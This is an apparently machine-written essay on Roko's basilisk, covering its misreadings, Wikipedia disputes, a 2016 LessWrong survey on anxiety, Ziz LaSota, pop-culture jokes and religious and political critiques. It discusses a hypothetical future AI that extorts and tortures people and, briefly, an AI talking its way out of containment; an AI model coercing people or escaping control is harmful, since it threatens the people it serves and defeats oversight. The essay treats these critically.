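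Roko's original text was available all along, and not every later writer moved further from it. IFLScience, a popular science site, quotes his sentence about potential donors and describes an AI that acts in humanity's interests.

### Rob Bensinger's correction

LessWrong's own account appeared on 5 October 2015, when the ban ended. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, announced the new wiki page and listed what he thought outsiders had got wrong. The first mistake he listed was the assumption that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Anyone with a few points on the site could publish a post there, so Roko's post didn't show that anyone else agreed with him, and other users had promptly rejected the argument.

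Bensinger's most useful point was about logic. Roko's claim was a conditional, a statement of the form "if P, then Q". It said roughly that if people build an AI based on CEV, it will punish those who gave too little. Someone who accepts this can go on to reason in opposite directions:

- People are going to build the AI, so it will punish those who give too little, and I had better give more.
- An AI that punishes people for giving too little would be intolerable, so nobody should build it.

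Roko argued for the second conclusion, while most retellings credited him with the first. Bensinger explained that asserting "if P, then Q" isn't the same as arguing "P, therefore Q". A person who asserts the conditional may be trying to show that P is false, or may have no opinion about P. Roko's case is slightly different, because he argued that nobody should allow the punishment, and so nobody should choose a design that led to it, rather than that it would never happen.

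The mistake matters because it turns a philosophical error into something like fraud. Bensinger compared accusing an imaginary Bob of using a bad argument to try to extort money with accusing him of owning a blog where someone else once posted a bad argument. The second accusation fit Yudkowsky's situation, but anyone who thought the basilisk was a fundraising pitch for his institute would accuse him of the first.

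Bensinger blamed RationalWiki for much of the confusion. At the time, its introduction described the basilisk as an argument "used" to persuade people to adopt certain beliefs about the singularity, or even to donate money. He complained that nobody gave an example of someone using it this way, and that other sites had repeated the claim anyway. Outer Places, for example, told readers that Roko wanted everyone to work at appeasing an all-powerful AI. By 2021 RationalWiki had reworded the introduction, but it still said that the basilisk suggests supporting such ideas financially. Much further down, the article reports Roko's wish to replace CEV.

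RationalWiki's reading had some basis. Roko's central paragraph says that a reader could give even more to avoid punishment, and his lottery scheme was a way of promising money to the cause. A hasty reader might well take this for a request. Bensinger showed that the press versions resembled RationalWiki's, but not that journalists had copied it. They could have arrived at the same moral by themselves, because a story about an all-powerful being that punishes those who don't serve it sounds so much like religion, a temptation Bensinger also mentioned.

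He also put a large share of the blame on his own side, because LessWrong's moderation policy had for years given users little chance to explain their views and left outsiders to piece the story together from rumors and fragments of the forum's logs. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* agrees that the ban had the opposite of its intended effect, and that outsiders took it as proof that members accepted the argument.

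Finally, Bensinger complained that the mocking tone of articles on Slate and RationalWiki could leave readers thinking that only forum users took these questions about decisions seriously. He compared this to first encountering string theory through an article making fun of a hobbyists' physics forum. The complaint is a little unfair to Auerbach, who told his readers that Newcomb's problem had baffled decision theorists for years.

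### The quarrel over Wikipedia

A Wikipedia administrator added a section about the basilisk to the site's article on LessWrong the day after Slate published Auerbach's piece. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and RationalWiki editor, first edited the article one day later and became its main maintainer. The basilisk got its own Wikipedia article in 2022.

Gerard's critics on LessWrong accuse him of using Wikipedia to pursue a grudge. They point out that he maintained Wikipedia's supposedly neutral article on the forum while working on RationalWiki's openly hostile one. In 2015, after other editors had folded the basilisk into the forum's general history, he gave it a separate section again. He also argued for a sentence implying that the taboo had lasted five years, lost the argument, and put the sentence back six months later. The same critics say he removed favorable material about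 LessWrong during this period. After complaints about a conflict of interest, Wikipedia's editors eventually barred him from editing about Scott Alexander, a prominent writer associated with LessWrong, though that decision wasn't about the basilisk.

Gerard answered that Wikipedia reports what reliable published sources say, and that reliable sources had written about the basilisk. When LessWrong users objected that some sources in the article led back to him, he replied that this only made him an expert on the subject. In a related dispute, he argued that criticizing a fringe movement doesn't create the same conflict of interest as promoting one.

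He had a reasonable case on the basilisk. Another administrator had written the section before he edited it, Slate's article was genuine press coverage, and the formal ban lasted just over five years, though people had begun to discuss the subject more openly before the ban ended. The complaint about his two roles is stronger. If a journalist relies on RationalWiki, and Wikipedia then cites the journalist, a critic's opinion can look like independent reporting. But there is no sign that this happened with Auerbach, whose article doesn't mention RationalWiki.

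A former Wikipedia administrator raised a separate objection on LessWrong. Wikipedia had at one point stated that, by Yudkowsky's own account, the basilisk had caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. The former administrator found that none of the three sources cited supported this. The claim seemed to come from Tiku's rumor about a single reader, which had perhaps grown out of Roko's remark that one person at the institute had terrible nightmares.

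That history leaves out two steps. Yudkowsky's deletion notice had mentioned psychological damage to at least some readers, and Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Each writer had made the claim only slightly stronger than the last, so Wikipedia's editors did not have to invent much.

A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* contained a small error. It reported Auerbach as saying that the singularity and the basilisk bring about "the equivalent of God itself". Auerbach wrote this only about the singularity, and he was describing what he took to be the view of Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users. Wikipedia had corrected the quotation by November.

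Wikipedia's sourcing rules, though sensible for most subjects, make this sort of story hard to get right. Its editors prefer published work that somebody has checked, and they give little weight to forum comments. But the people who knew what had happened wrote about it mainly on forums, and the published articles came from outsiders trying to summarize a deleted discussion.

### Did the deletion make it famous?

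People often cite the basilisk as an example of the *Streisand effect*, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. RationalWiki calls the affair a spectacular failure to control supposedly dangerous information.

The ban probably made the argument famous. RationalWiki's editors point out that LessWrong users had posted plenty of silly extensions of the forum's ideas, and that other users voted almost all of them down and forgot about them. Roko's post already had a negative score when Yudkowsky deleted it. Armstrong's story about Dave had appeared on the same forum five months earlier. Yudkowsky left it alone, and it never became nearly as well known.

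However, the two posts differed in other ways. Roko's seemed to endanger anyone who read it, which made for a good story. It also had a memorable name, and Yudkowsky's reply gave journalists something to quote. If he had deleted the post without a word, or shouted at Roko and left the post up, the result might have been different. The timing also suggests that deletion alone wasn't enough. Two years passed before the first press report that RationalWiki cites, and four before Slate's article. In the meantime, RationalWiki's editors had to write the story down in a form that outsiders could follow.

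None of this shows that deleting things usually backfires. When the ban ended, one LessWrong user observed that people notice censorship only when it fails. If a forum's moderators delete 100 posts and one becomes famous, outsiders hear only about that one and may conclude that deletion always fails, even though it worked the other 99 times.

The same user cited Reddit, where an automatic filter on the technology forum removed posts about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another user doubted that active members could overlook such things for long, but a third described someone who took three years to discover that their account was invisible to everyone else. These cases also came to light eventually, so they can't show how often quiet removal succeeds.

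Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky had wanted the attention. One argued that someone so clever surely knew about the Streisand effect, so he must have been trying to promote his site when he shouted in capital letters and announced a ban. Bensinger thought it far more likely that Yudkowsky had been angry and in a hurry. Others pointed out that LessWrong carried no advertising and that the publicity had made Yudkowsky look foolish.

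## Who was frightened, and of what

Some people were frightened of the basilisk, but the early evidence is mostly second-hand. It gives no numbers and little detail about what they thought would happen, or to whom.

### The first reports

The earliest report of anyone being frightened comes from Roko. According to LessWrong, he responded to the objection that nobody could take the threat seriously enough to act on it by saying that one person at the Singularity Institute was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares", but wished to remain anonymous.

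Roko was an intern at the institute, so he could easily have known about the nightmares. But he was describing someone else's nightmares to support his own argument, and a report about an anonymous person is hard to check. If he was right, they began before he published anything, presumably because of discussions inside the institute. In that case, deleting his post couldn't have prevented them. The person probably feared being punished themselves, since Roko's AI was supposed to punish people who already worked on existential risk.

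Yudkowsky's deletion notice claimed that the post had done psychological damage to "at least some readers", but didn't say how many or what had happened to them. Because he deleted the post within hours, he can only have known about people's immediate reactions. In 2014 he wrote that "nobody has actually been bitten by it", probably meaning that no future AI had gained a real motive to hurt anyone. That would not contradict his earlier claim, since a threat that doesn't work can still distress people.

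RationalWiki's editors had more direct contact with frightened readers, some of whom emailed them for help. *Roko's basilisk* cites one distressed comment on LessWrong but doesn't give the number of emails. People who write to strangers for help are likely to be among the worst affected, so the emails are good evidence that some readers suffered but weak evidence of how the average reader reacted.

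Some of these readers were distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. The editors noticed that many of them seemed to share Yudkowsky's view that a copy of you is you, so in fearing for the copy they were fearing for themselves. The same is probably true of the forum users who tried to work out how to erase all evidence of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct and torture them. None of these reports describes anyone frightened for the copies as separate people.

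A few people took the argument seriously without any sign of panic. Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He was writing to fellow neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic political movement. Roko estimated a 1 in 500 chance of harm to himself.

Gwern Branwen, a longtime LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and found it funny that everyone claimed to know who was affected "when they don't know any such people". This was one user's impression, but an active member was better placed to judge than most of the journalists who wrote about the forum. LessWrong's users hadn't generally accepted Roko's arguments, as Rob Bensinger noted in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), but people can reject an argument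 and still find it frightening.

### The 2016 survey

The best numbers come from a survey of LessWrong's readers and of people who had left for related blogs. A user called ingres ran it from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and published the results in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The survey had 3,083 respondents, but only about half answered the question about anxiety. ingres included several questions on the basilisk because one or two would have left too much room for speculation.

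When ingres asked people whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) said yes. Another 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. About one in five had felt some anxiety, though even a single moment of it was enough for a yes.

ingres also asked about the longest time they had spent worrying.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
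|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| Longer than a month | 8 | 0.5% |

In these answers, 804 people reported spending some time worrying, although only 331 had said earlier that they ever felt anxious. Perhaps many respondents counted a minute's thought as worry but not as anxiety. ingres wrote that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes the 714 who hadn't worried at all. Without them, it is 88% (711 of 804).

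The fear passed quickly for most people, but eight had worried for more than a month, and four of them chose "years". At the time of the survey, 29 people (1.8%) were worrying about the basilisk, and 60 more (3.7%) said they were, but only because they worried about everything. The Nation (2025) wrote that the basilisk remains "a traumatizing thought experiment" for many rationalists, as people in LessWrong's wider community call themselves. That might describe some of the eight, but not most of the people who answered the survey.

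Far fewer people said Roko's argument was correct (75, or 5.1%) than had felt anxious about it (331). Another 339 (23.1%) thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Even if all 75 had felt anxious, they would make up less than a quarter of those who had.

Some of the 75 may not have meant their answer. Eight of them also said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. A few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and ingres regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to measure how many respondents were joking. Some believers might have skipped the questions out of embarrassment, but ingres found only eight people who refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk and then answered the next section.

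Only about 36 of the 75 respondents who accepted the argument thought ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for reasons of decision theory. Among all respondents, 199 thought so, while 253 thought the main danger was that the basilisk made everyone involved look foolish. One respondent in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called it "silly and mildly off-putting".

Donations are a useful check, because the threat is supposed to make people give money. People who believed in the basilisk and people who had worried about it were each about twice as likely as other respondents to donate to MIRI. But the believers' donations came to only $6,601, an average of about $88 across all 75, and the most common donation among people who had worried was $10. Roko's AI demanded 100% of their disposable income, so hardly any of them can have been trying to comply. ingres suspected that people who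 worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk. The survey can't settle this, and a single joke answer reporting a large donation could have distorted the totals.

ingres also tested David Auerbach's suggestion in Slate that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it, but an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder made a much bigger difference. That is what you would expect if the fear depended more on how prone someone was to worry than on the strength of the argument.

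The respondents chose to take part, so we can't use their answers to estimate what proportion of LessWrong's users had been afraid. People with strong feelings about the basilisk may have been more likely to answer, but those it hurt most may have left the community years before. Only 239 respondents still read LessWrong regularly, compared with 1,137 who regularly read Slate Star Codex. Still, hundreds of people reported at least a moment's anxiety, and a handful reported much more.

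ingres also didn't ask whether people feared for themselves, for others or for simulated copies. Only about a fifth had read the argument in Roko's own post, and almost as many had read it on RationalWiki, which gives the copies a much larger part, so two people who gave the same answer may have had different threats in mind.

### Ziz LaSota

The best-known person to have written about such a fear is Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose followers the press calls the Zizians. Al-Sibai wrote in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* (2025) that LaSota had become national news after her adherents allegedly killed a US Border Patrol agent. Her views on the basilisk are not evidence for that allegation.

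The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she said she had come to believe that if she "persisted in trying to save the world", all the unfriendly AIs would join forces and torture her for as long as the universe lasted. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* used the same quotation to support a statement that she "believes the basilisk to be real". Its editors have since changed the statement to say that she was preoccupied with the basilisk.

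The softer wording is better, because LaSota describes almost the opposite of Roko's threat. Roko's friendly AI punishes people who do too little to bring it about, which gives them a reason to help. LaSota describes unfriendly AIs that punish someone for trying to save the world, which is a reason to stop. She was afraid for herself, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention copies.

LaSota described other fears in *Net Negative*, a blog post about a 2016 workshop on AI safety strategy. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran the workshop. LaSota warned that her memories were old and some details might be wrong. She recalled telling two friends and a CFAR staff member that she was "suffering from basilisks". She refused to describe them, even when pressed, because sharing the details might do harm. She used the plural, so it isn't clear whether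 Roko's argument was one of them. Her silence followed the same principle as Yudkowsky's ban and had the same drawback, since other people couldn't explain what was wrong with ideas she wouldn't describe.

The basilisks take up only a few sentences of a very long post. Most of it is about LaSota's fear of being "net negative", or doing the world more harm than good. She worried that she would be sure she was right, turn out to be wrong and contribute to the destruction of the world. When a more experienced person at the workshop told her they expected her to be net negative, she proposed that if enough people whose judgment she trusted shared that view, she would leave the AI safety community for good, gradually drop her contacts there and avoid reading anything it published. She wanted to have as little influence as possible on the AI that would decide the future.

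This was mainly a fear for others. LaSota wanted that AI to benefit all sentient life, including animals, and she didn't trust meat-eaters to bring this about. In a comment under the post, she wrote that she was still orienting her life around "saving the world", so if the threat of torture was meant to make her stop, it apparently hadn't worked by then.

The Nation gave the basilisk a larger role, reporting that LaSota saw her group as the only true rationalists and the ones intent on solving it. Others familiar with her ideas have emphasized different ones. Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, told the Times that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone is already "a chunk of the way" toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult. One LessWrong user thought LaSota had misread decision theory as advice to always retaliate aggressively. Another considered this a caricature and read her as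 favoring retaliation even when it makes things worse, as long as other people can predict it and so avoid provoking her.

These are opinions about what LaSota believed, and they don't establish why anyone was killed. The basilisk would be a poor explanation anyway, since hundreds of people told ingres they had felt anxious about it, and most of those who worried got over it within an hour.

### If you are worried

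You have no reason to fear the basilisk. Nobody knows enough about any future AI for it to blackmail them in this way, and once an AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing you for what you did before then. Reading about the argument doesn't change this. You don't have to donate money, erase your old forum posts or settle whether a copy of you would be you.

Knowing this doesn't always make the feeling go away. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* acknowledges an apparent consensus on LessWrong that this kind of extortion doesn't work on people, but finds the reasons given for this inconclusive. Another user wrote that many of the objections made them feel better, but still discussed the probability that "I'll be tortured". Someone in this position may get more help from a therapist, as RationalWiki's editors suggest, than from another argument. The editors add that other badly frightened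 readers have worked through it and calmed down.

The editors also remind readers that decision theories aren't binding on humans. You can refuse to obey an imaginary AI even if a theory seems to imply that you should.

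## Jokes, songs and criticism of the technology industry

After 2014, many people first came across the basilisk as a joke. A cartoonist, a pop star and television writers used it, and essayists cited it as an example of what was wrong with the people building AI. Many of these versions leave out the tortured copy. Writers who mention the basilisk are usually more interested in the people who might be afraid of it.

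### The xkcd comic

On 21 November 2014, four months after Slate's article, Randall Munroe published a strip about Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment in his webcomic xkcd. According to the transcript in *1450*, a page on the fan site explain xkcd, one character says that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into releasing it. Another, the troublemaker Black Hat, opens the box at once. The AI, a small glowing star, asks him to put it back. When he refuses, it fills the panel with light and shouts until he gives in.

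The basilisk appears only in the caption that pops up when readers hold the mouse over the strip. In it, the speaker is trying to create an AI that will torture people forever unless they have mocked "the Roko's Basilisk people". The caption doesn't mention simulated copies, and the joke is on the people who take the argument seriously.

The caption also contains a decent objection to Roko. The fan site explain xkcd points out that Munroe's AI is the same as the basilisk except that it targets the opposite side. If Roko's threat gives you a reason to help the AI, Munroe's gives you an equally good reason to laugh at it. Yudkowsky had raised this problem of rival AIs under Roko's post. The site also raises the possibility that Munroe thought people were really trying to build the basilisk, which it calls a well-known misconception.

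LessWrong's users discussed the xkcd strip in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One user suggested that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks. Whenever someone said the forum was terrified of the basilisk, users could agree and offer to sell them one. Another user thought it would make more sense to give the toys to people who didn't donate.

Others were annoyed. One user complained that thousands of readers would first hear about the AI-box experiment alongside a much less important idea that Munroe had told them to mock. That's a fair complaint, because whether people could safely contain a powerful AI is a serious question unrelated to Roko's donors.

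Yudkowsky replied on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, which Munroe hadn't mentioned. Moderators removed it for breaking their rule about being nice and later restored an edited version. A LessWrong user advised him to sound amused instead, admit that everyone had overreacted and point people to his better work. Another doubted that any tone would help, since critics would call him unrepentant if he joked and secretive if he kept quiet. The first user's advice was probably still worth trying.

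A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had also removed people from LessWrong's Facebook group for what he considered stupid comments, some of which mocked the basilisk. He had already admitted that deleting Roko's post was a mistake, but he removed them without warning or explanation, and one spent months wondering what the offense had been.

### Grimes and Elon Musk

In the 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", the Canadian musician Grimes played a character called Rococo Basilisk, a pun on Roko's basilisk and the ornate 18th-century style. According to Spin, she told the music channel Fuse that the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but is also a bit like Marie Antoinette. Grimes didn't describe her as a copy of anyone.

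Three years later, on 7 May 2018, Elon Musk tweeted just the words "Rococo basilisk", as Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) reported. He and Grimes appeared together at the Met Gala that night. In a story from the gossip column Page Six, which Fox News ran as *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes*, an unnamed source said the couple had met online about a month earlier, after Musk thought of the joke and discovered that Grimes had already made it. An insider added that Grimes said nobody else had understood it in three years, and that both of them were "poking fun at AI".

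The tweet and the video confirm that both made the pun. The rest of the story depends on anonymous gossip. Nothing in it suggests that either was afraid of the basilisk, and it involves no simulated copy.

Journalists now had to explain Roko's argument to readers interested in a celebrity couple. An article in The Conversation that discussed the Met Gala also explained Newcomb's problem and Pascal's wager. It then raised the possibility that we already live in a simulation where the AI is rewarding or punishing us. In that version, the readers themselves would be the simulated victims, as in Stuart Armstrong's story about Dave.

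Later in 2018 Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", with the singer HANA. According to the press release, quoted by Mike Brown in *Grimes*, a report for the technology site Inverse, she wrote the song in the character of a girl group making propaganda for AI, inspired by the North Korean band Moranbong. Just by listening to it, people would show support for their future AI overlords, who would then be "less likely to delete your offspring". This asked much less of people than Roko's AI, which wanted all their disposable income.

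The song presents copying minds as a way to avoid death, and no copy suffers in it. Grimes urges listeners to upload their minds and tells them they aren't even alive without a backup on a drive.

It's unclear how much of this Grimes meant. According to TIME, some fans took her line about AI rewarding its supporters as flippant, but she has since become more openly devoted to the technology. She could be enthusiastic about AI without believing that it will punish anyone. Paper (2018), a pop culture magazine, claimed that she "firmly believes in the concept of coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that Roko wanted the Singularity Institute to abandon, but it quoted nothing from her to support this.

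### On television and in fiction

The HBO comedy "Silicon Valley" used the basilisk in its fifth season, in 2018. Gilfoyle, a programmer and self-described Satanist, reasons that if an all-powerful AI is inevitable, it will punish people who didn't help it, so he had better help. He fears that the AI will punish him personally, and the scene doesn't mention a simulated copy. It makes fun of a man who sneers at everything but still wants to be on good terms with a future godlike AI.

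"Plaything", a 2025 episode of the science-fiction series "Black Mirror", is much less closely related to Roko's argument. In 1994 a games journalist gets an early copy of a game full of small digital creatures. The game's designer regards them as alive. An acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for fun, and the journalist murders him. The journalist then spends decades helping the creatures grow more powerful, until they take over the country's computers and reach into human minds.

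The plot depends on simulated suffering, because the journalist's actions make sense only if the creatures can feel. But the creatures aren't copies of people, and nobody hurts them to threaten anyone, so the episode is closer to Bostrom's idea of mind crime than to the basilisk. The journalist also devotes his life to bringing a superintelligence to power, as the basilisk's threat is meant to make people do, but out of love for the creatures rather than fear.

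In *Roko's Wager*, a short story published in Sci Phi Journal in 2022, the AI itself suffers. Engineers who take the thought experiment seriously spend decades building the basilisk, and it brings humanity great benefits. Nobody predicted that it would be unhappy and find its own existence a burden. This story has no simulated copies either, but it takes an artificial mind's pain more seriously than most retellings of Roko's argument do.

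### Beth Singler and implicit religion

The best-known academic treatment is by Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI. She analyzes the basilisk as *implicit religion*, a concept from the English priest and scholar Edward Bailey. Bailey looked in seemingly secular places, such as a pub, for the kinds of commitment people associate with religion.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler examines how the argument draws on older religious arguments, how the forum reacted to it, and how people expected the singularity to behave like a being with its own intentions. This expectation interested her because these people wanted to perfect human rationality, which they defined in contrast to religion. They mocked religion, and some called believers "Goddists". Her subject is partly how these forums separated themselves from religion, and how an argument so much like a religious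 one still appeared in them.

In a later interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Singler calls the basilisk an example of "the eternal tormentor model of AI", provided you can follow its "very convoluted logic". She thinks futurists mostly borrow from a simplified version of Western European Protestantism, in which God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perhaps good. People who already imagine God this way can easily give a superintelligent AI the same role.

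In *dont read this post*, Singler (2016) published an abstract ahead of a conference. In it, the AI punishes people from its past by creating "perfect virtual simulations based on their data". The journalist Sally Adee used almost the same words in *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, a mocking essay in The Last Word on Nothing that also quotes Singler. Ed Simon then cited Adee and repeated the Singler quotation in Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, where the AI also punishes the dead in simulations. These writers probably didn't all notice the religious parallel independently.

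Adee said that the AI and most religions offer the same deal, in which a benevolent superintelligence exists and will torture you forever if you don't support its agenda. Simon instead drew a comparison with Jonathan Edwards, the New England minister whose 1741 sermon on hell made his listeners scream and sob. He called the basilisk's believers "Digital Calvinists" and thought their problem was too much reason rather than too little.

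The comparison with Calvinism is weak in one important respect. Edwards believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nobody could earn it, but Roko's donors could buy their safety with a large donation, or even a lottery ticket. This is closer to the medieval Church's sale of indulgences, which reduced people's punishment after death in return for money and which John Calvin condemned.

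Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes the basilisk as "AI hell" in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He considers it a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, the AI-worshipping church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded. Levandowski claimed in 2023 that "a couple thousand people" were joining him. The basilisk has no church, and only 75 people in the 2016 LessWrong survey said Roko's argument was correct. It is more famous than Way of the Future, but Epstein gives no evidence that it has more believers. He concedes that many people who imagine such scenarios may be joking.

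### Whether it matters that the basilisk resembles hell

An argument can resemble a religious doctrine and still be correct. If an engineer's flood warning reminds a town's residents of Noah, they should still check the river.

Singler hasn't made this mistake. She said in 2016 that her paper would not debate the argument's logic or validity. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, explain that their training as anthropologists taught them not to make such judgments. Religious believers might also object to such judgments, since calling something religious is an insult only if religion is foolish. Singler told Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Belief in the future* that people often use the word "rationality" for things they agree with.

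The basilisk fails because its reasoning about threats is flawed, whether or not it resembles religious teaching about hell. Some writers treat that resemblance as if it settled the matter. According to West Coast Stat Views, the story is about "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less".

The story's resemblance to tales of judgment and eternal punishment helps explain why people found it so gripping. If such tales frighten people whether or not they are true, then the fear that some clever people felt at this one is very weak evidence that the threat is real.

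### Political criticism

Shuja Haider connected the culture around AI with neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement, in "The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel", a 2017 essay for the left-wing Viewpoint Magazine. He discussed the basilisk as an example of *hyperstition*, a term that Nick Land, a philosopher and leading neoreactionary, coined for an idea that makes itself come true. For example, a rumor that a bank is about to fail makes itself come true if it leads all the bank's customers to withdraw their money.

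The basilisk fits this description only in part. If enough people feared the AI and donated, it might arrive sooner, but their donations wouldn't make it punish anyone. The fear could just as easily lead people to stop the project, and it led Roko to ask for a different design.

Elizabeth Sandifer put the basilisk in the title of a book of essays, "Neoreaction a Basilisk" (2017). The title essay discusses Yudkowsky alongside Land and Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like a monarchy. Sandifer is interested in thinkers whose systems lead them to conclusions they can't bear, and Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko fits that theme well. But the book's blurb describes a cult that receives messages from the displeased AI it worships, a funny description that doesn't fit LessWrong's users or Roko.

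The two groups had connections. Michael Anissimov, formerly of the Singularity Institute, became a neoreactionary. Peter Thiel gave money to the institute and invested in Yarvin's software company. None of this shows that worrying about AI leads people to oppose democracy. When the news site TechCrunch linked LessWrong with neoreaction in 2013, Yudkowsky replied that the forum supported Enlightenment values and was not part of a neoreactionary conspiracy.

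World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) asks what doomsday Thiel is so worried about and why he seems to be working on both sides of it. The only answer it offers is the basilisk. This is a guess, though the title presents it as fact. Thiel was already backing the institute in 2007, three years before Roko wrote his post, so the basilisk can't have been his original reason for supporting it.

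The most forceful political criticism is Albert Burneko's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, which he wrote for Defector in September 2026 after two engineers from the AI company Anthropic warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone. One of them put the chance above 10% within a decade. The other had quit, but Burneko noticed that most people who make such predictions keep working on AI. He concluded that they want everyone to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public stops questioning whether to build it and asks only how.

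Burneko thinks the basilisk works by the same trick. It starts with a fixed idea of the future, and people must adapt to it now, before they have had a chance to choose anything else. He calls this an "enticement to abandon the concept of human intention altogether" and considers it fascist. In his version, which doesn't mention simulated copies, the AI threatens people who refuse to help or try to stop it, and possibly their descendants.

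This is a good criticism of the usual retelling, in which a sensible person gives in and helps build the AI. It doesn't apply to Roko, who thought people still had a choice and wanted them to build something else, or to Yudkowsky, who evidently doesn't regard AI as inevitable. In a 2023 article for Time, which Singler and Eiviler quote, Yudkowsky called for governments to enforce a halt to advanced AI, by bombing data centers if necessary.

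Burneko's argument is stronger against people inside the companies, though some of them would answer that AI will be safer if they stay than if they leave it to someone more reckless. That reply also depends on the assumption he objects to, that somebody will build it. He weakens his case by dismissing current AI as autocorrect, which is a poor description of the systems of 2026. But his point about choice doesn't depend on that description, since who gets to decide matters even more if the technology is powerful.

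### What the mockery was aimed at

The table groups eight pieces that mock or criticize the basilisk according to their main target. Several have more than one target, so other readers might classify some of them differently.

| Piece | Main target | Does the AI punish a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki | Credulity | Yes |
| Slate | Moral recklessness | Yes, and readers may already be simulations |
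| xkcd | Credulity | No |
| The Last Word on Nothing | Disguised religion | Yes |
| Orbiter | Disguised religion | Yes |
| Epstein | Disguised religion | No |
| West Coast Stat Views | Credulity | Yes |
| Defector | Wealth and power | No |

Simulated copies appear in five of the eight works, but the idea that a simulation can suffer isn't the main target of any of them. Six are mainly about people believing something silly or rebuilding religion without noticing.

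Of these jokes, RationalWiki's voodoo doll comparison comes closest to implying that a simulated person feels nothing, but its editors were mainly making fun of people who feared for themselves. For readers who "can't muster sympathy for a future copy" of themselves, Adee jokes in passing about a version in which the AI travels back in time and kidnaps the original person. Her joke is about whether readers would care what happened to their copy, and she never denies that it would feel pain.

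Epstein quotes a marketing executive who was amused that people who spend all day on computers think the world is a computer simulation, just as people who worked outdoors once worshipped the sun. The joke is about what our world is made of and leaves open whether a simulated person could feel. West Coast Stat Views is the only one of the eight to raise this question directly, and it doesn't dismiss the possibility.

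At most one of the eight pieces mocks the idea that simulations can suffer, and only in a passing comparison. The sample is small and not random. Anonymous commenters may well have been ruder about simulated minds than people writing under their own names.

LessWrong's defenders mostly addressed the charge of credulity, pointing out that its users had broadly rejected Roko's argument. This answers Munroe's joke about "the Roko's Basilisk people" well, since there were very few such people. It is less effective against Auerbach's complaint in Slate about moral recklessness, because Yudkowsky had chosen torture over dust specks.

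## What the episode did to concern for simulated suffering

People who mocked the basilisk rarely mocked the idea that a simulated person could suffer, but they may have discredited it anyway. Someone who first hears of simulated suffering in a story about gullible forum users could easily dismiss the idea along with them.

The episode could have had four effects. Its association with Roko's argument might have made simulated suffering seem absurd. Outsiders might have concluded that anyone who worries about simulated copies is really afraid for themselves. Researchers might have avoided the subject to protect their reputations. The publicity might also have helped, by reaching people who would otherwise never have thought about simulated suffering. More than one of these could have happened, since the same story can put off a grant committee and interest a student.

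No study seems to have measured any of them, so the evidence is indirect.

### Weirdness points

Peter Hurford's *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014) offers the best explanation of how the basilisk could have made simulated suffering seem absurd, although it mentions neither the basilisk nor simulated suffering. Hurford was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and suggested that other people will put up with only so many of their many unusual opinions.

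People are less likely to believe something that sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, and less likely still if hardly anyone else believes it. One odd opinion also makes everything else about a person seem odd, which psychologists call the halo effect. If you try to persuade your friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders, they will probably resist all of it. Hurford guessed that you would do much better by pushing just one of these.

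LessWrong's users later applied this idea to the basilisk. People have to accept several strange ideas before the question of anyone's pain comes up, and someone who dismisses the threat may never consider whether the copy could feel anything. A reader of Katja Grace's *The economy of weirdness* (2015) similarly argued that people will accept a story with one fantastical premise, but that adding more usually weakens it.

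Grace, a researcher and blogger, thought the budget was too simple. She described seven ways weirdness might work, one of which supports Hurford's worry. When people dislike you, they often come to dislike what you stand for. If Slate's readers decided that LessWrong's users were morally reckless, they might have taken simulated suffering less seriously simply because those users cared about it.

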